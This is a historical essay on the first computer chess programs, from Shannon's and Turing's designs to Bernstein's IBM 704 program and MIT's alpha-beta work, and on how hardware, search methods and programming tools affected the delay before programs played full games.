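Turing never finished coding his chess program, and the Glennie game was a hand simulation. Stein and Ulam also wrote that his code had looked only one move ahead, and the laboratory mistakenly takes this to mean that he had already programmed a computer to play chess.

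### Bernstein's program

Alex Bernstein, a mathematician at IBM who had captained his high school chess team, led the development of the first well-documented program to play the full game of chess. Most of what we know about how he came to write it comes from an interview in Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think*. *The mystery of Alex Bernstein* (Markoff, 2019) quotes the interview at length.

A colleague suggested the project and was then transferred, so Bernstein at first carried on alone. He spent six months going through about 500 openings in a standard reference book and scoring positions, but gave up because he could make no sense of the results. He had not yet read Shannon and did not know about the work at Los Alamos. For his second attempt he used *My System*, a strategy book by the master Aron Nimzowitsch, whose principles he thought he could turn into code. He then learned of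 Turing's work and read at least one of Shannon's papers. He visited Shannon at MIT for a day or two, and Shannon approved of the plan.

Bernstein had already spent half a year on the problem before he read Shannon's paper, which complicates any measurement of delay. Histories usually present his program as Shannon's type B put into practice, as History of Information does. The program does resemble type B, but some of what Bernstein used came from his failed first attempt, before he read the paper, including a measure of how many squares each side controlled around its own king.

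The program reduced the search by working through a list of questions about the position in order of importance. The first was whether the king was in check, because then nothing else mattered. If two pieces were giving check, capturing one would not help and the king had to move. The next question was whether the program could win material or was in danger of losing any, with a rook counting for more than a pawn. Later questions covered castling, bringing out pieces and occupying open files (columns with no pawns in the way). The program collected moves that answered these questions until it had seven. This gave type B a definite rule for choosing which moves to explore, which Shannon had left out.

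It then repeated the procedure for the opponent's replies, and so on for four plies. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *The Bernstein Chess Program*, it scored positions on material, mobility, control of squares and the defence of the king, and took about eight minutes a move. With seven moves at each ply, the number of positions is

7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,800

which is the figure in the educational film of 1958. At the fourth ply, the program looked at 2,401 of the 810,000 positions in a full search, or 0.3%.

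Choosing the seven moves took so much computation that the program spent about 0.17 seconds on each position, more than 50 times as long as MANIAC did at 12 minutes a move. The program was also about thirteen times the size of the Los Alamos program. It came within 200 words of filling the 704's memory, which IBM had doubled from about 4,000 words while Bernstein was working.

Bernstein's program used only half of Shannon's type B strategy. It selected seven moves to consider in each position, but it stopped at four plies whether or not the position was quiet. If the right move was not among the seven, searching deeper would not have found it.

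We know the date of the first run only roughly, but most accounts give 1957. Bernstein described the program at the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop on artificial intelligence, and the computer scientist John McCarthy remembered it as still under construction then. Getting it to run took two years of work. Bernstein first tried it without an audience, and a bug made it resign on its first move.

He said that it came to play "a sort of respectable beginner's game", with an occasional remarkably good move. He told the *New Yorker* in November 1958 that he had never lost to it, though once or twice it had played well enough to rattle him. The Computer History Museum's *First Tests* says that novices could beat it, while History of Information says that it could beat an inexperienced opponent, and both are probably true.

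Bernstein's recollections don't support the claim, sometimes made, that the master Edward Lasker played against his program. He remembered that Lasker introduced him to Ulam and posed for photographs for *Life* magazine. *Life* had wanted the teenage Bobby Fischer, who asked for $2,500. Lasker posed for a dollar, at a board with a rented sixteenth-century ivory chess set. *Life* never ran the pictures, but some years later a Time-Life book on mathematics printed one of Bernstein and Lasker in front of the 704, which readers could easily mistake for a record of a match.

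There is better evidence that outsiders tested the program. Bernstein and his colleagues described it at a computing conference in Los Angeles in 1958. Bernstein and Michael de V. Roberts wrote about it in *Scientific American* that June, and *Chess Review* published another account in July. Other groups then asked for copies and kept finding bugs for several years. This was a much harder test than a film or a magazine article, because the program had to run for people who had not written it and had no reason to hide its mistakes.

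The Los Alamos group soon wrote a full-board version for MANIAC II, which played a game in about November 1958, though they never published its details. So even without Bernstein, someone would have had a full-game program running by the end of 1958, which suggests that the date of the first full game depended little on the luck of one project.

### The Soviet BESM program

There is little evidence for the claim, sometimes made, that the BESM, an early Moscow computer, played full games of chess as early as Bernstein's program for the 704. Books by the Soviet computing pioneer Anatoly Kitov, the first from 1956, mention a BESM program that solved mates in two and three. Other sources name Vladimir Kurochkin as its author. Kitov also mentioned a program by V. D. Kukushkin for the ending with king and two bishops against a lone king. Neither program played a whole game.

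A mate in three takes a search of about five plies. If Kurochkin's program ran by 1956, it may have been the first to search that far in chess. It was not the first to solve mate problems, since Prinz's program had solved mates in two almost five years earlier.

Later Soviet sources make an unreported full-game program look unlikely, though they can't rule it out. Markoff lists a June 1956 article in the magazine *Chess in the USSR* whose title asks whether a chess automaton was possible at all. He also summarizes a paper by two programmers, Evgrafov and Zadyhailo, on their work in 1961 and 1962. They complained that only small, isolated groups worked on chess, and only occasionally. They had heard the mathematician Georgy Adelson-Velsky claim that his program played at about the fourth category, a low grade in the Soviet system, but he had not published its games. If a BESM had played full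 games in 1957, Evgrafov and Zadyhailo would probably have known and mentioned it. Unless a dated game or program listing turns up, there is very little evidence for the Soviet claim to priority.

### Newell, Shaw and Simon

Newell published his first chess design in 1955, while working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He proposed a program that would work towards explicit goals and adapt its methods with experience. He didn't code it in that form. He, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw first wrote a program that proved theorems in logic, and the chess program they described in 1958 was a new design on similar lines.

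Newell, Shaw and Simon divided their program's work among goals such as keeping the king safe, keeping the balance of material, controlling the centre and developing the pieces. Each goal had its own move generator, a routine that proposed only moves serving that goal. The centre generator, for instance, proposed advancing a central pawn two squares or making a move that prepared the advance. If a goal was irrelevant to the position, the program ignored it and that goal's generator proposed nothing.

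The program then checked each proposed move against the other goals. The check against the material goal, for example, was meant to catch a pawn advance that helped in the centre but lost a knight. The program followed each line until the position was quiet with respect to every active goal. It kept a separate value for each goal and compared them in order of priority, instead of adding everything into one score as Shannon and Bernstein did, so no amount of central control could make up for a lost piece. It could also accept the first move that was good enough, without looking for the best.

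All this was meant to let a program play sensibly after looking at very few positions. The approach was closer to how people seem to choose moves than anything that had run before, but it was much harder to program. The three men had worked out the goals for the opening and left much of the rest for later. When the paper appeared, the program had not yet played a game. They had simulated parts of it by hand, and they expected it to take an hour or more per move on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer.

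In 1958 this was a detailed design with some working code, so it doesn't count as a demonstration of full-game chess. Dating it by its publication would give it the same date as Bernstein's program, which other people were already running.

### Kotok and McCarthy

Alan Kotok and four other students of McCarthy's developed the last program in this early series at MIT between 1959 and 1962. They started from Bernstein's ideas and from routines that McCarthy and Paul Abrahams had written for the IBM 704. Like Bernstein's, their program picked out plausible moves and searched only those. At McCarthy's suggestion they added alpha-beta pruning, which he had recommended to Bernstein at Dartmouth without convincing him.

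The students wrote the program partly in Fortran, an early high-level programming language, and partly in assembly language, which is closer to the machine's own instructions. They ran it on whatever computer time they could find. Once MIT had an IBM 7090, a faster successor to the 704, a move took five to 20 minutes, which was no quicker than the eight minutes Bernstein's program took.

By 1962, when the students graduated, the program had played parts of four games. Kotok, then about 20, described it in a laboratory memo and in his bachelor's thesis that June, and compared its play to that of an amateur with about 100 games of experience. This was the programmers' own judgement, based on only four partial games. The program had no proper outside test until 1966 and 1967, after McCarthy had moved to Stanford. There it played a Soviet program by telegraph in the first match between two chess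 programs, and lost three points to one.

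## How long the delay was

Shannon's design is the best one to measure from because its manuscript (8 October 1948), talk (9 March 1949) and publication (March 1950) all have firm dates. The table shows the time from each of these dates to five later events. For example, Prinz's program first ran in November 1951, two years and eight months after the talk. For the Los Alamos and Bernstein programs only the year is certain, so their cells give a range, measured to January and December of that year.

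| End event | From the manuscript | From the talk | From publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partial run: Prinz, November 1951 | 3 y 1 m | 2 y 8 m | 1 y 8 m |
| Reduced board: Los Alamos, 1956 | 7 y 3 m to 8 y 2 m | 6 y 10 m to 7 y 9 m | 5 y 10 m to 6 y 9 m |
| Full game: Bernstein, 1957 | 8 y 3 m to 9 y 2 m | 7 y 10 m to 8 y 9 m | 6 y 10 m to 7 y 9 m |
| First tournament game: Mac Hack, January 1967 | 18 y 3 m | 17 y 10 m | 16 y 10 m |
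| Defeat of the champion: Deep Blue, May 1997 | 48 y 7 m | 48 y 2 m | 47 y 2 m |

The MIT program Mac Hack played its first tournament against people more than three years before the first tournament between programs, which took place in 1970.

The strictest test of Shannon's design would be type A on a full board. Prinz's program wasn't really a test of the design, the Los Alamos program ran type A only on the small board, and Bernstein's used a selective search. The earliest candidate is therefore the game on MANIAC II in about November 1958, nine years and eight months after the talk. This assumes the Los Alamos group kept its old search method, because it never published the details.

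Other end points give very different delays. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, repeats a claim that Turing published a program in 1951 that could play the full game. Counting that as the first full game would cut the delay from Shannon's talk to between two and three years, but Turing's program was simulated by hand and his essay came out in 1953. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) instead dates superhuman play to 2006, about 57 years after the talk, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the best human 2851. That comparison is uncertain because Rybka's rating came from a Swedish list based on games between programs, and Elo ratings from separate groups of players are not directly comparable.

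### How much the uncertain dates matter

Sources differ by a year on the date of Bernstein's program. The Computer History Museum dates it to 1958, but the Barbican Centre's online exhibit of IBM material, *Alex Bernstein demonstrates how IBM's AI can play a game of chess*, gives 1957. The Chess Programming Wiki gives 1957 on its page about the program and 1958 in its list of early programs. The dates for the printed report also differ. Bernstein, Arbuckle and colleagues presented *A chess playing program for the IBM 704* (1958) at a conference on 6–8 May 1958, but the museum's catalogue entry for the paper is dated March 1959.

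The delay is therefore ten years and five months if measured from Shannon's manuscript to the catalogue date, but only six years and ten months if measured from his publication to January 1957. The choice doesn't change the general picture much.

Counting from publication instead of from the manuscript cuts Prinz's delay by nearly half, from 37 months to 20. The same 17 months are about 3% of Deep Blue's delay.

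### Waiting for the machine

Some of each delay passed before the computer that ran the program existed. Let S be the date of the design, M the date when that computer was working, and R the date of the run. Then

delay = (M − S) + (R − M)

The first bracket is the wait for the machine, and the second is the time from the machine to the demonstration. (If the machine is older than the design, the first bracket is zero and the second is simply R − S.)

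The machine dates need some checking. The Ferranti Mark 1 reached Manchester in February 1951. The Computer History Museum's *Ferranti Mark I computer* dates a photograph of it at the university to 1950, which is probably a cataloguer's approximation. MANIAC I first ran successfully in March 1952. IBM announced the 704 in 1954 but delivered the first ones to customers only around the end of 1955, so December 1955 is a reasonable date for M. Using Shannon's talk as S gives the following split.

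| Program | Machine working | Wait for the machine | Machine to demonstration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prinz | February 1951 | 1 y 11 m | 9 m | 2 y 8 m |
| Los Alamos | March 1952 | 3 y | 3 y 10 m to 4 y 9 m | 6 y 10 m to 7 y 9 m |
| Bernstein | about December 1955 | 6 y 9 m | 1 y 1 m to 2 y | 7 y 10 m to 8 y 9 m |

The wait for the machine makes up about 70% of the delay for Prinz, 40% for Los Alamos and 80% for Bernstein. If we date the 704 from its announcement in May 1954 instead, Bernstein's share falls to between 59% and 66%.

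We can't tell from this split whether chess programs were mostly held up by a lack of computers, because M is the date of the machine a program ran on, and an earlier machine might have been able to run it. In Prinz's case, the university's own Mark 1 was working by April 1949, a month after Shannon's talk. If a mate solver would have fitted on it, the wait for a machine was one month, and the remaining two years and seven months had some other cause.

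Bernstein's wait is even harder to interpret, because for most of those years he hadn't read Shannon and had no chess program to run. MANIAC, which ran a type A search in 1956, had been working since 1952. Using MANIAC's date for M in Bernstein's row gives a wait of three years, followed by almost five to almost six years in which a computer that could run some kind of chess program already existed. It is unclear whether MANIAC could have played the full game in a bearable time.

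Waiting for a machine and writing the program can also overlap. Bernstein's program took about two years to get running, so he must have started by 1955 or soon after, when hardly anyone had a 704. The finished program needed the 704's enlarged memory, and a machine that could hold it came later than December 1955. Bernstein therefore spent part of the wait writing code.

The Los Alamos figures are the most informative of the three. MANIAC stood in the same laboratory as the people who eventually wrote the program, and about four years passed before it played chess. A missing machine can't explain those years. (It had other work, including calculations for thermonuclear weapons.)

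### An author's own design, or the idea in anyone's hands

All the delays so far measure how long it took for anyone to run Shannon's idea. They don't measure how long an author took to run his own design, which Shannon never did. History of Information's *Shannon Issues the First Technical Paper on Computer Chess* calls his paper entirely theoretical. He did build a chess machine out of relays in 1949 or 1950 that could handle about six pieces, but it was a special-purpose device for small positions, like Torres Quevedo's endgame machine, and not the program in the paper.

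Newell's first chess design never ran, so it gives no delay to measure. He described it in a RAND report that Bitsavers, an archive of old computer documents, lists under December 1954, and he presented it at a conference in March 1955. His chess paper with Shaw and Simon followed three and a half years later, in September 1958, but it described a different program, which had not yet played a game. Histories that date that program to 1958, such as the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*, are probably dating the paper.

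Newell had almost no wait for a machine, since RAND's JOHNNIAC dates from about 1954. He moved to Pittsburgh early in 1955 to program a chess machine with Simon and Shaw. According to Simon's memoir *Allen Newell* (1997), they soon switched to geometry and then to logic for "technical and accidental reasons". Their logic program worked as a hand simulation by 15 December 1955 and ran on a computer the next summer, six to nine months later. The same three people, with the same computer, could evidently get a new kind of program running in well under a year once they had settled on one.

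### Designs that never ran

Simon also mentioned that in 1952 he had described a program extending Shannon's ideas but had not implemented it. That makes six early designs that their authors never ran. A list of successful programs leaves out all six, so it makes the typical delay look much shorter than it was.

The table below uses the end of 1962 as its cut-off. Designs that had not run by then are *censored*, meaning that we know only their minimum delay. Most of the programs that did run have no dated design, so we count their delays from roughly when work began, which if anything makes them too long.

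| Design | Start | Run by its authors | Delay by the end of 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuse | 1945 | none | at least 17 years |
| Machiavelli | 1947–48 | none | at least 14 years |
| Turochamp | late summer 1948 | none | at least 14 years |
| Shannon | October 1948 | none | at least 14 years |
| Prinz | 1949 | November 1951 | 2 to 3 years |
| Simon | 1952 | none | at least 10 years |
| Newell | December 1954 | none | at least 8 years |
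| Los Alamos | probably 1952 or later | 1956 | under 5 years |
| Bernstein | about 1955 | 1957 | about 2 years |
| Kotok and McCarthy | 1959 | parts of games by 1962 | about 3 years |

The median delay for the four programs that ran is two or three years. When all ten are ranked by delay, the median falls between the fifth and the sixth, neither of which had run, so it is at least eight years and we can't put an upper limit on it. Leaving out the failures makes the typical delay look at most a quarter to a third as long as it was.

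Uncertain dates hardly affect this result. Stezano writes in a History.com article that Turing finished his code in 1950 but failed to get it working on the Ferranti Mark 1 in 1951, whereas according to other accounts he never finished coding it. Counting Turochamp's delay from 1950 would reduce its minimum from 14 years to 12 but would not change the median. The median would also stay the same if the Kotok program were treated as unfinished, since it had played only parts of games, or if the 1958 program by Newell, Shaw and Simon were added as an eleventh design with a short delay.

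The choice of which designs to include matters more. Zuse's routines may not have included a way to choose a move, and the half-sentence about Simon's design in a memoir is too little to check it against. Without those two, four of the remaining eight designs ran within five years and the other four had not run after eight years, so the median could be anywhere in between. The table omits the Hungarian engineer Tihamér Nemes because sources conflict on whether he built his electromechanical solver for mates in two. The Chess Programming Wiki lists only a 1949 design, while another history says he built it. If he did, a machine was solving these problems about two years before Prinz's program, though it wasn't a stored-program computer.

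One can fairly object to counting the unrun designs as long delays, because some of their designers barely tried to run them. Turing thought that a clear description had already settled the main point, and Newell found a problem he liked better. A design can also go unused because it isn't good enough. In the late 1960s, when programs had been playing full games for about ten years, the statistician I. J. Good published a 29-point plan for a chess program. Marsland (1987), in *Searching for Chess*, reports that nobody claimed to have written a program from it. He thought that some of the points were too naive and that it wasn't clear how to carry out others.

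On the other hand, the table probably has too few failures. We know about Simon's design because he became famous and happened to mention it 45 years later in a memoir of Newell. An engineer who sketched a chess program in 1952 but never got computer time would have left no record, while a program that played even a poor game that year would be in every history of computer chess.

The date when *anyone* first ran a design still depends on whether somebody wanted to run it. Turochamp first ran in 2004, about 56 years after Turing and Champernowne tried it out and 51 years after the rules appeared in print. A programmer could have coded the published rules decades earlier, but by then programmers had better chess programs to write.

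## Computer speed, memory and search method

People usually explain the long wait by saying that the computers of the early 1950s were too slow for chess or had too little memory. We can roughly test both explanations because we know how many positions each design had to examine and how quickly two of the early programs examined them.

### What the machines offered

| Computer | Instructions a second | Fast memory | In kilobytes |
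|---|---|---|---|
| Ferranti Mark 1 | about 800 | 512 words of 20 bits | 1.3 |
| MANIAC I | about 10,000 | 1,024 words of 40 bits | 5.1 |
| IBM 704, as Bernstein used it | about 42,000 | 8,192 words of 36 bits | 37 |
| IBM 7090 | about 240,000 | 32,768 words of 36 bits | 147 |

Fast memory here means the memory the computer took its instructions from directly. The two older machines also had magnetic drums, which held far more but were slower to access. The Mark 1's drum held about 80 kilobytes. *Computing at LASL in the 1940s and 1950s* (Lazarus, Voorhees and colleagues, 1978) gives the capacity of MANIAC's drum as 10,000 words, or 50 kilobytes. A program too large for the fast memory could still run in pieces, with each piece fetched from the drum when needed.

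The speeds for the two IBM machines are approximate. UC Irvine's course notes, *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), list the 704 at "42Khz", which seems to mean 42,000 operations per second. For the 7090, the forum user bob, in *Forty five years ago*, quotes another poster's clock rate of about 480 kHz. Most instructions took at least two clock cycles, so 240,000 instructions per second is probably a little high. But Lazarus and colleagues rate the 7090 at about seven times the power of the 704, which is roughly consistent with these speeds.

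Lists of early chess programs often understate MANIAC's memory. The UC Irvine notes and *Computers and Chess* both list it as 600 words, but that was the length of the chess program.

### Whether the programs fitted

A full-board chess program should have fitted in MANIAC's memory of 40,960 bits. Shannon's type A design needed about 3,000 bits of working memory, plus the program. The Los Alamos program, a type A program for a small board, took 600 words of 40 bits, or 24,000 bits. Together these come to about 27,000 bits, and the remaining third of the memory would have held several hundred more instructions. The full board needs routines for bishops, castling and *en passant*, but a bishop's routine is nearly the same as a rook's.

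The programmers blamed the small board on MANIAC's slowness. Mark Wells, one of the group, gave this reason in his chapter of the laboratory's history. Stein and Ulam wrote in Computers and Automation that memory was usually a less serious limit than time, because clever coding could reduce what the machine had to store. Others have blamed memory. Chessprogramming wiki's *MANIAC I* quotes a 2008 newspaper article to that effect, and Sayle, in *Los Alamos chess game 2 (after P-K3) is solved*, writes that computers of the time couldn't handle a full board. The programmers are the more reliable sources, and the arithmetic supports their explanation.

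Memory mattered more for selective programs. Bernstein's program used about 7,000 words of 36 bits, six times MANIAC's fast memory and 25 times the Mark 1's. His method of choosing seven moves per position could not run until there was a machine like the 704, except in pieces from a drum.

### The Los Alamos search on a full board

MANIAC took about 12 minutes over the roughly 234,000 final positions of its four-ply search, which is 325 positions a second. (At Stein and Ulam's figure of ten minutes it would be 390. The 20 minutes that some accounts give comes from a single move, on which the machine gave up its queen to Kruskal.)

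Ordinary chess has about 1.5 million positions at the same depth. MANIAC would have needed 77 minutes to search them at the slower rate and 64 minutes at the faster rate.

Friedel's *A Short History of Computer Chess* and *Computers and Chess* both give the commonly quoted figure of three hours for the program with bishops. The figure must refer to the full board, because the other pieces already fill the small board's back rank. Stein and Ulam wrote only that a move on the full board would take "over one hour". The three hours may come from multiplying 12 minutes by their factor of 16, which gives three hours and 12 minutes. At 325 positions a second, a three-hour search would reach 3.5 million positions, which means about 43 moves at every turn, well above the average.

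Sayle gives about two hours, citing another 1957 article by the Los Alamos group. This is plausible if each position also took longer to score. The evaluation counted available moves, and a full-board position has about 1.6 times as many, which would raise 77 minutes to about two hours. One to two hours is therefore a better estimate than three.

At that speed, a 40-move game would have taken MANIAC 50 to 80 hours. Sayle adds that the machine ran for only about five hours between failures. If the failures came at random, they would have interrupted roughly one move in four at 77 minutes per move, but only one in 25 at 12 minutes. The operators could have set up the position again and continued the game, but the interruptions would have frustrated them.

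Yet the group could have played full chess on MANIAC by searching three plies instead of four. A three-ply search of the full board has 35³ = 42,875 final positions, which would take a little over two minutes. But it ends on the program's own move, so it misses any recapture that follows. Stein and Ulam sensibly chose to keep the depth and shrink the game, so the small board doesn't show that full chess was out of reach.

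MANIAC was older and slower than the best computer at Los Alamos, according to Stein and Ulam's article. The laboratory had received its first IBM 701 in 1953 and later used 704s. At the chess program's rate of about 34 instructions per position, a 704 would have searched all 1.5 million positions in about 20 minutes. This estimate could be off by a factor of about two in either direction, because instructions on different machines did different amounts of work.

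### How alpha-beta pruning works

All these times are for a program that examines every line. Alpha-beta pruning lets it skip many of them and still choose the same move. In the earlier minimax example with nine positions, Black's replies to A score +1, +4 and +6; the replies to B score +9, −7 and +3; and the replies to C score 0, +2 and −6.

1. The program scores all three replies to A. Black would choose the +1, so White is sure of at least +1.
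2. It scores the first reply to B, +9. This settles nothing, because Black may have something better.
3. It scores the second reply to B, −7. Black can now hold B to −7 or less, and White already has +1 from A. The third reply can't rescue B, so the program skips it.
4. It scores the first reply to C, 0. That is already worse for White than +1, so the program skips the other two.

White still plays A, after scoring six positions instead of nine. The +1 here is *alpha*, the score that the side choosing the move can already guarantee. *Beta* is the score to which the opponent can already limit that side.

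A beta cut-off needs three plies. In Marsland's example, one of Black's replies limits White to a score of 5. The program then looks at another reply and finds that White can answer it with a move worth 6. Black would therefore prefer the first reply, so the program skips White's remaining answers to the second.

The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had reached the −7 first under B, it would have scored only five positions. If it had taken White's moves in the order B, C, A, it would have scored all nine, because it would have had no good move to compare the bad ones with.

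In the best case, with b moves per position and an even depth of d plies, the number of final positions is

2 × b^(d/2) − 1

This gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 for the small example. For 30 moves per position and four plies, it gives 2 × 30² − 1 = 1,799 instead of 810,000.

The formula adds the lines needed for two proofs. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, the program needs only one good White move in each position but must check every Black reply. Two of the four plies are Black's, so this takes 30 × 30 = 900 lines. To prove that White can get no more than that score, the program must check every White move but needs only one good Black reply to each, which takes another 900 lines. The line in which both sides play their best moves belongs to both proofs, so the program scores it once.

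The best case assumes that the program tries the best move first wherever the order matters, but a program that could always do that would not need to search. For moves in random order, a common rule of thumb is that the program examines b^(3d/4) positions, or about 27,000 in this example. That is 15 times the best case but only a thirtieth of the full search. Simple rules, such as trying captures first, bring a program closer to the best case. Friedel writes that alpha-beta looks at about the square root of the positions, and UC Irvine writes that it doubles the depth a program can search. Both descriptions apply to nearly perfect ordering.

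### Who thought of it, and when

Friedel and the Irvine notes both credit alpha-beta to Newell, Shaw and Simon, whose 1958 paper showed that a program could prune a minimax search. But McCarthy had already urged it on Bernstein at Dartmouth in the summer of 1956. Marsland reports that Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore, who analysed the method in 1975, traced the idea to McCarthy and his group at MIT.

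The details took much longer to settle. Marsland considers a 1963 paper by the Soviet mathematician Alexander Brudno the first thorough treatment. Some early versions kept only one of the two bounds, so they missed *deep* cut-offs, in which a score from near the top of the search rules out a move several plies down. Knuth and Moore's version passes both bounds down the tree. Their paper has what Marsland calls the most elegant proof of the best-case formula.

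McCarthy's suggestion came seven years after Shannon's talk. The idea didn't require a computer, because it follows from comparing two scores in a table of nine numbers, and Shannon and Turing had both already described the minimax rule it applies to. It also needs hardly any memory, just two numbers for each ply. So this part of the delay came from a missing idea, which someone could have had in 1949.

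Stein and Ulam's article gives a sense of how much alpha-beta could reduce the search. They took a position with about 31 moves a turn and counted 890 million lines of six plies. They expected computers to become 50 to 100 times faster within two or three years, but estimated that even the faster machines would need well over two hours for a single move. With the best move ordering, alpha-beta reduces the 890 million lines to about 60,000. With random ordering, the rule of thumb gives about five million, so by this estimate alpha-beta would still have cut the search by a factor of more than 170, a larger gain than they expected from new hardware.

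### What the machines of 1951 and 1952 could have searched

The table applies the rates of Prinz's program on the Ferranti Mark 1 (a move every two seconds) and the Los Alamos program on MANIAC I (325 positions a second) to several searches of the full board, assuming 30 moves per position. The row for Turochamp is based on a guess that each of the 900 positions after Black's first reply leads to zero to four further positions from captures.

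| Search | Final positions | Ferranti Mark 1 | MANIAC I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turochamp (two plies, then captures) | 900 to 4,500 | 30 minutes to 2½ hours | 3 to 14 seconds |
| Every move, three plies | 27,000 | 15 hours | 1½ minutes |
| Every move, four plies | 810,000 | 19 days | 42 minutes |
| Every move, six plies (Shannon's example) | 729 million | 46 years | 26 days |
| Four plies, alpha-beta at its best | 1,799 | 1 hour | 6 seconds |
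| Six plies, alpha-beta at its best | 53,999 | 30 hours | 3 minutes |

Alpha-beta would have made a four-ply search practical on MANIAC. Even with the moves in random order, searching the 27,000 positions would have taken a minute and a half. With 35 moves per position, the same rule of thumb gives about 43,000 positions and a little over two minutes. These figures leave out the time needed to sort moves, and the rule is unreliable for such shallow searches, but even a search several times slower would have taken far less than the 42 minutes needed without alpha-beta. A full-board, four-ply program could have answered within a few minutes on a machine that existed in the spring of 1952.

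Even alpha-beta pruning would not have made the Mark 1 fast enough. A four-ply search would have taken an hour per move with perfect move ordering and 15 hours with random ordering. Shannon's six-ply search would have been impractical on that machine with any method imaginable at the time.

Two seconds a position may be too pessimistic, though. MANIAC carried out only about 12 times as many instructions per second as the Mark 1, yet its program examined 650 times as many positions. The rest of the difference, a factor of about 50, came from the programs and from the Mark 1's tiny fast memory, since Prinz's program kept copying its board to the drum and back. A program that used 34 instructions a position would have examined about 24 positions a second on the Mark 1. But the Los Alamos program was more than twice as large as the Mark 1's fast memory, so a programmer couldn't simply have copied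 it to the Mark 1.

A better search method didn't guarantee a fast program either. The MIT students' program used alpha-beta on the much faster 7090 but still took 5 to 20 minutes a move because, like Bernstein's, it did a lot of work at each position to decide which moves to try.

### Chess in one kilobyte

The Mark 1 had 1,280 bytes of fast memory, and programmers later wrote chess programs for computers with less. Peter Jennings released MicroChess in December 1976 for the KIM-1, a single-board computer with 1,152 bytes of memory, and the program used 924 of them. In the early 1980s David Horne wrote 1K ZX Chess for the Sinclair ZX81, a home computer with 1,024 bytes, and his program used 672.

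Horne's program had no castling, promotion or *en passant*, and it looked hardly any further than its own next move. MicroChess couldn't work out these special moves, so the user had to handle them manually. It scored its moves mainly on mobility and captures, and followed series of captures a few plies deep. Neither program played well, but both could play a human from the usual starting position on a full board.

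The methods Jennings and Horne used were available in 1951. Their programs kept a list of pieces, as Prinz's did, and stepped each piece across the board much as Shannon had described. Turing's rules also combined mobility with series of captures. Jennings and Horne mostly added skill at fitting code into a small amount of memory.

The comparison makes the Mark 1 look better than it should, for two reasons. The KIM-1 and the ZX81 had keyboard and display routines in permanent memory, which isn't counted in the kilobyte, though a Mark 1 programmer could have kept such routines on the drum. Instructions also took up less room on the later machines. The 924 bytes of MicroChess correspond to roughly 450 instructions. On the Mark 1 every instruction took 20 bits, so 450 of them would have filled about 9,000 of its 10,240 bits and left about 60 words for the board and everything else. That is very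 tight, though the drum could have held the overflow.

The larger difference was speed. The KIM-1's processor carried out about 300,000 instructions a second, nearly 400 times as many as the Mark 1. MicroChess took about three seconds a move at its fastest setting and about 100 at its normal one. If the Mark 1 had needed the same number of instructions, a move would have taken nearly 20 minutes at the fast setting and more than ten hours at the normal one. So a kilobyte was enough for a poor game of chess in 1951, but the machine would have moved within a reasonable time only at the lowest level of play.

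### Could the Ferranti Mark 1 have run Turochamp?

Histories often say that Turing's rules were too complex for the Mark 1. Turing and Prinz seem to have believed something similar, since they concluded that no program for the machine could play a whole game.

This claim is almost certainly wrong about memory. The whole Los Alamos program took up three kilobytes. Turochamp had more rules, including castling and the position-play value, but even a program five times the size of the Los Alamos one would have filled less than a fifth of the drum. The square roots were not an obstacle either, because they apply only to small whole numbers and a short table would have supplied them. Prinz had already shown that a chess program could run on the Mark 1 while moving its data to and from the drum.

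Time was a problem, because at Prinz's rate a Turochamp move would have taken between half an hour and two and a half hours, and a 30-move game between 15 and 75 hours. Positions with many captures would have taken longer. Turing played the Glennie game by hand in roughly 7 to 14 hours, partly by skipping calculations that the rules required, so he may well have been faster than his computer. Alpha-beta could have reduced the 900 positions to about 160 with the moves in random order and to 59 at best, cutting that part of the search to a few minutes, but nobody is known to have suggested it until two years after Turing's death.

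The Mark 1 could therefore have run Turochamp, but not fast enough for anyone to play a game against it in one sitting. Turing might have had the machine choose a few moves in a chosen position, as Prinz did with his mate problem, and that would have been the first run of a chess program with an evaluation function. MANIAC was much faster, and from March 1952 it could have searched the positions Turochamp needed within seconds. Even if Turing's rules had required ten times as much work per position as the Los Alamos rules, a move would have taken no more than two or three minutes. So for the last two years of Turing's life, there was a computer in New Mexico that could have played his game at a comfortable pace.

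## Programmers, programming tools and access to machines

MANIAC I at Los Alamos was fast enough by the spring of 1952 to play a simple game of chess on the full board, but its first chess program, which used a smaller board, dates from 1956. Part of those four years went into writing the program. How much depends on how hard coding was, how many people worked on the program, and what else the machine's owners wanted it to do.

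### Writing code without an assembler

Programmers on the Ferranti Mark 1 wrote each 20-bit instruction as four teleprinter characters, each representing five bits. A stroke (/) stood for 0, E for 1, @ for 2, A for 3, a colon for 4 and so on up to 31, and regular users learned the list by heart. They wrote the least significant digit first, so they wrote 100 (4 + 3 × 32) as ":A".

The programmer also decided where in memory every instruction and number went. If he had left one out, he had to shift everything after it and correct every jump to the old places. On the Mark 1 he had to plan the transfers between the drum and the fast memory as well.

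Prinz was as well prepared for this as anyone. Turing's programming manual for the machine was notoriously hard to follow, and Prinz wrote a much clearer one. Alick Glennie, who beat Turing's paper program in 1952, wrote a system called Autocode for the Mark 1 that same year. It translated a more readable notation into machine instructions, but it came too late for Prinz, and few other people used it.

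MANIAC's programmers also worked with numerical codes, two instructions to a 40-bit word. But their whole chess program fitted in the fast memory, so unlike Prinz they had no transfers to plan.

An assembler lets the programmer write short names for instructions and memory locations and then works out the numbers, so a late insertion no longer means renumbering by hand. IBM 704 users had an assembler by the mid-1950s. Fortran, which IBM released for the 704 in April 1957, could also translate whole formulas and loops. That suited an evaluation function, but early Fortran didn't allow recursion (a routine calling itself), which programmers now usually use to write a minimax search. The MIT students who used Fortran on the 7090 still wrote part of their program in assembly language.

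Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had to keep lists of goals, moves and reasons whose length nobody could predict. For this they used IPL (Information Processing Language), which they had developed for their logic program. Each item in an IPL list holds the address of the next, so a program can lengthen or shorten the list as it runs without moving the other items. IPL was slow because an interpreter had to decode every instruction each time the program reached it. This must have contributed to the expected time of an hour or more per move.

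The dates show no clear effect of better tools. The MIT students had Fortran and took about three years, while Bernstein's group took about two without it. But the students were also studying for their degrees.

### How much work the programs took

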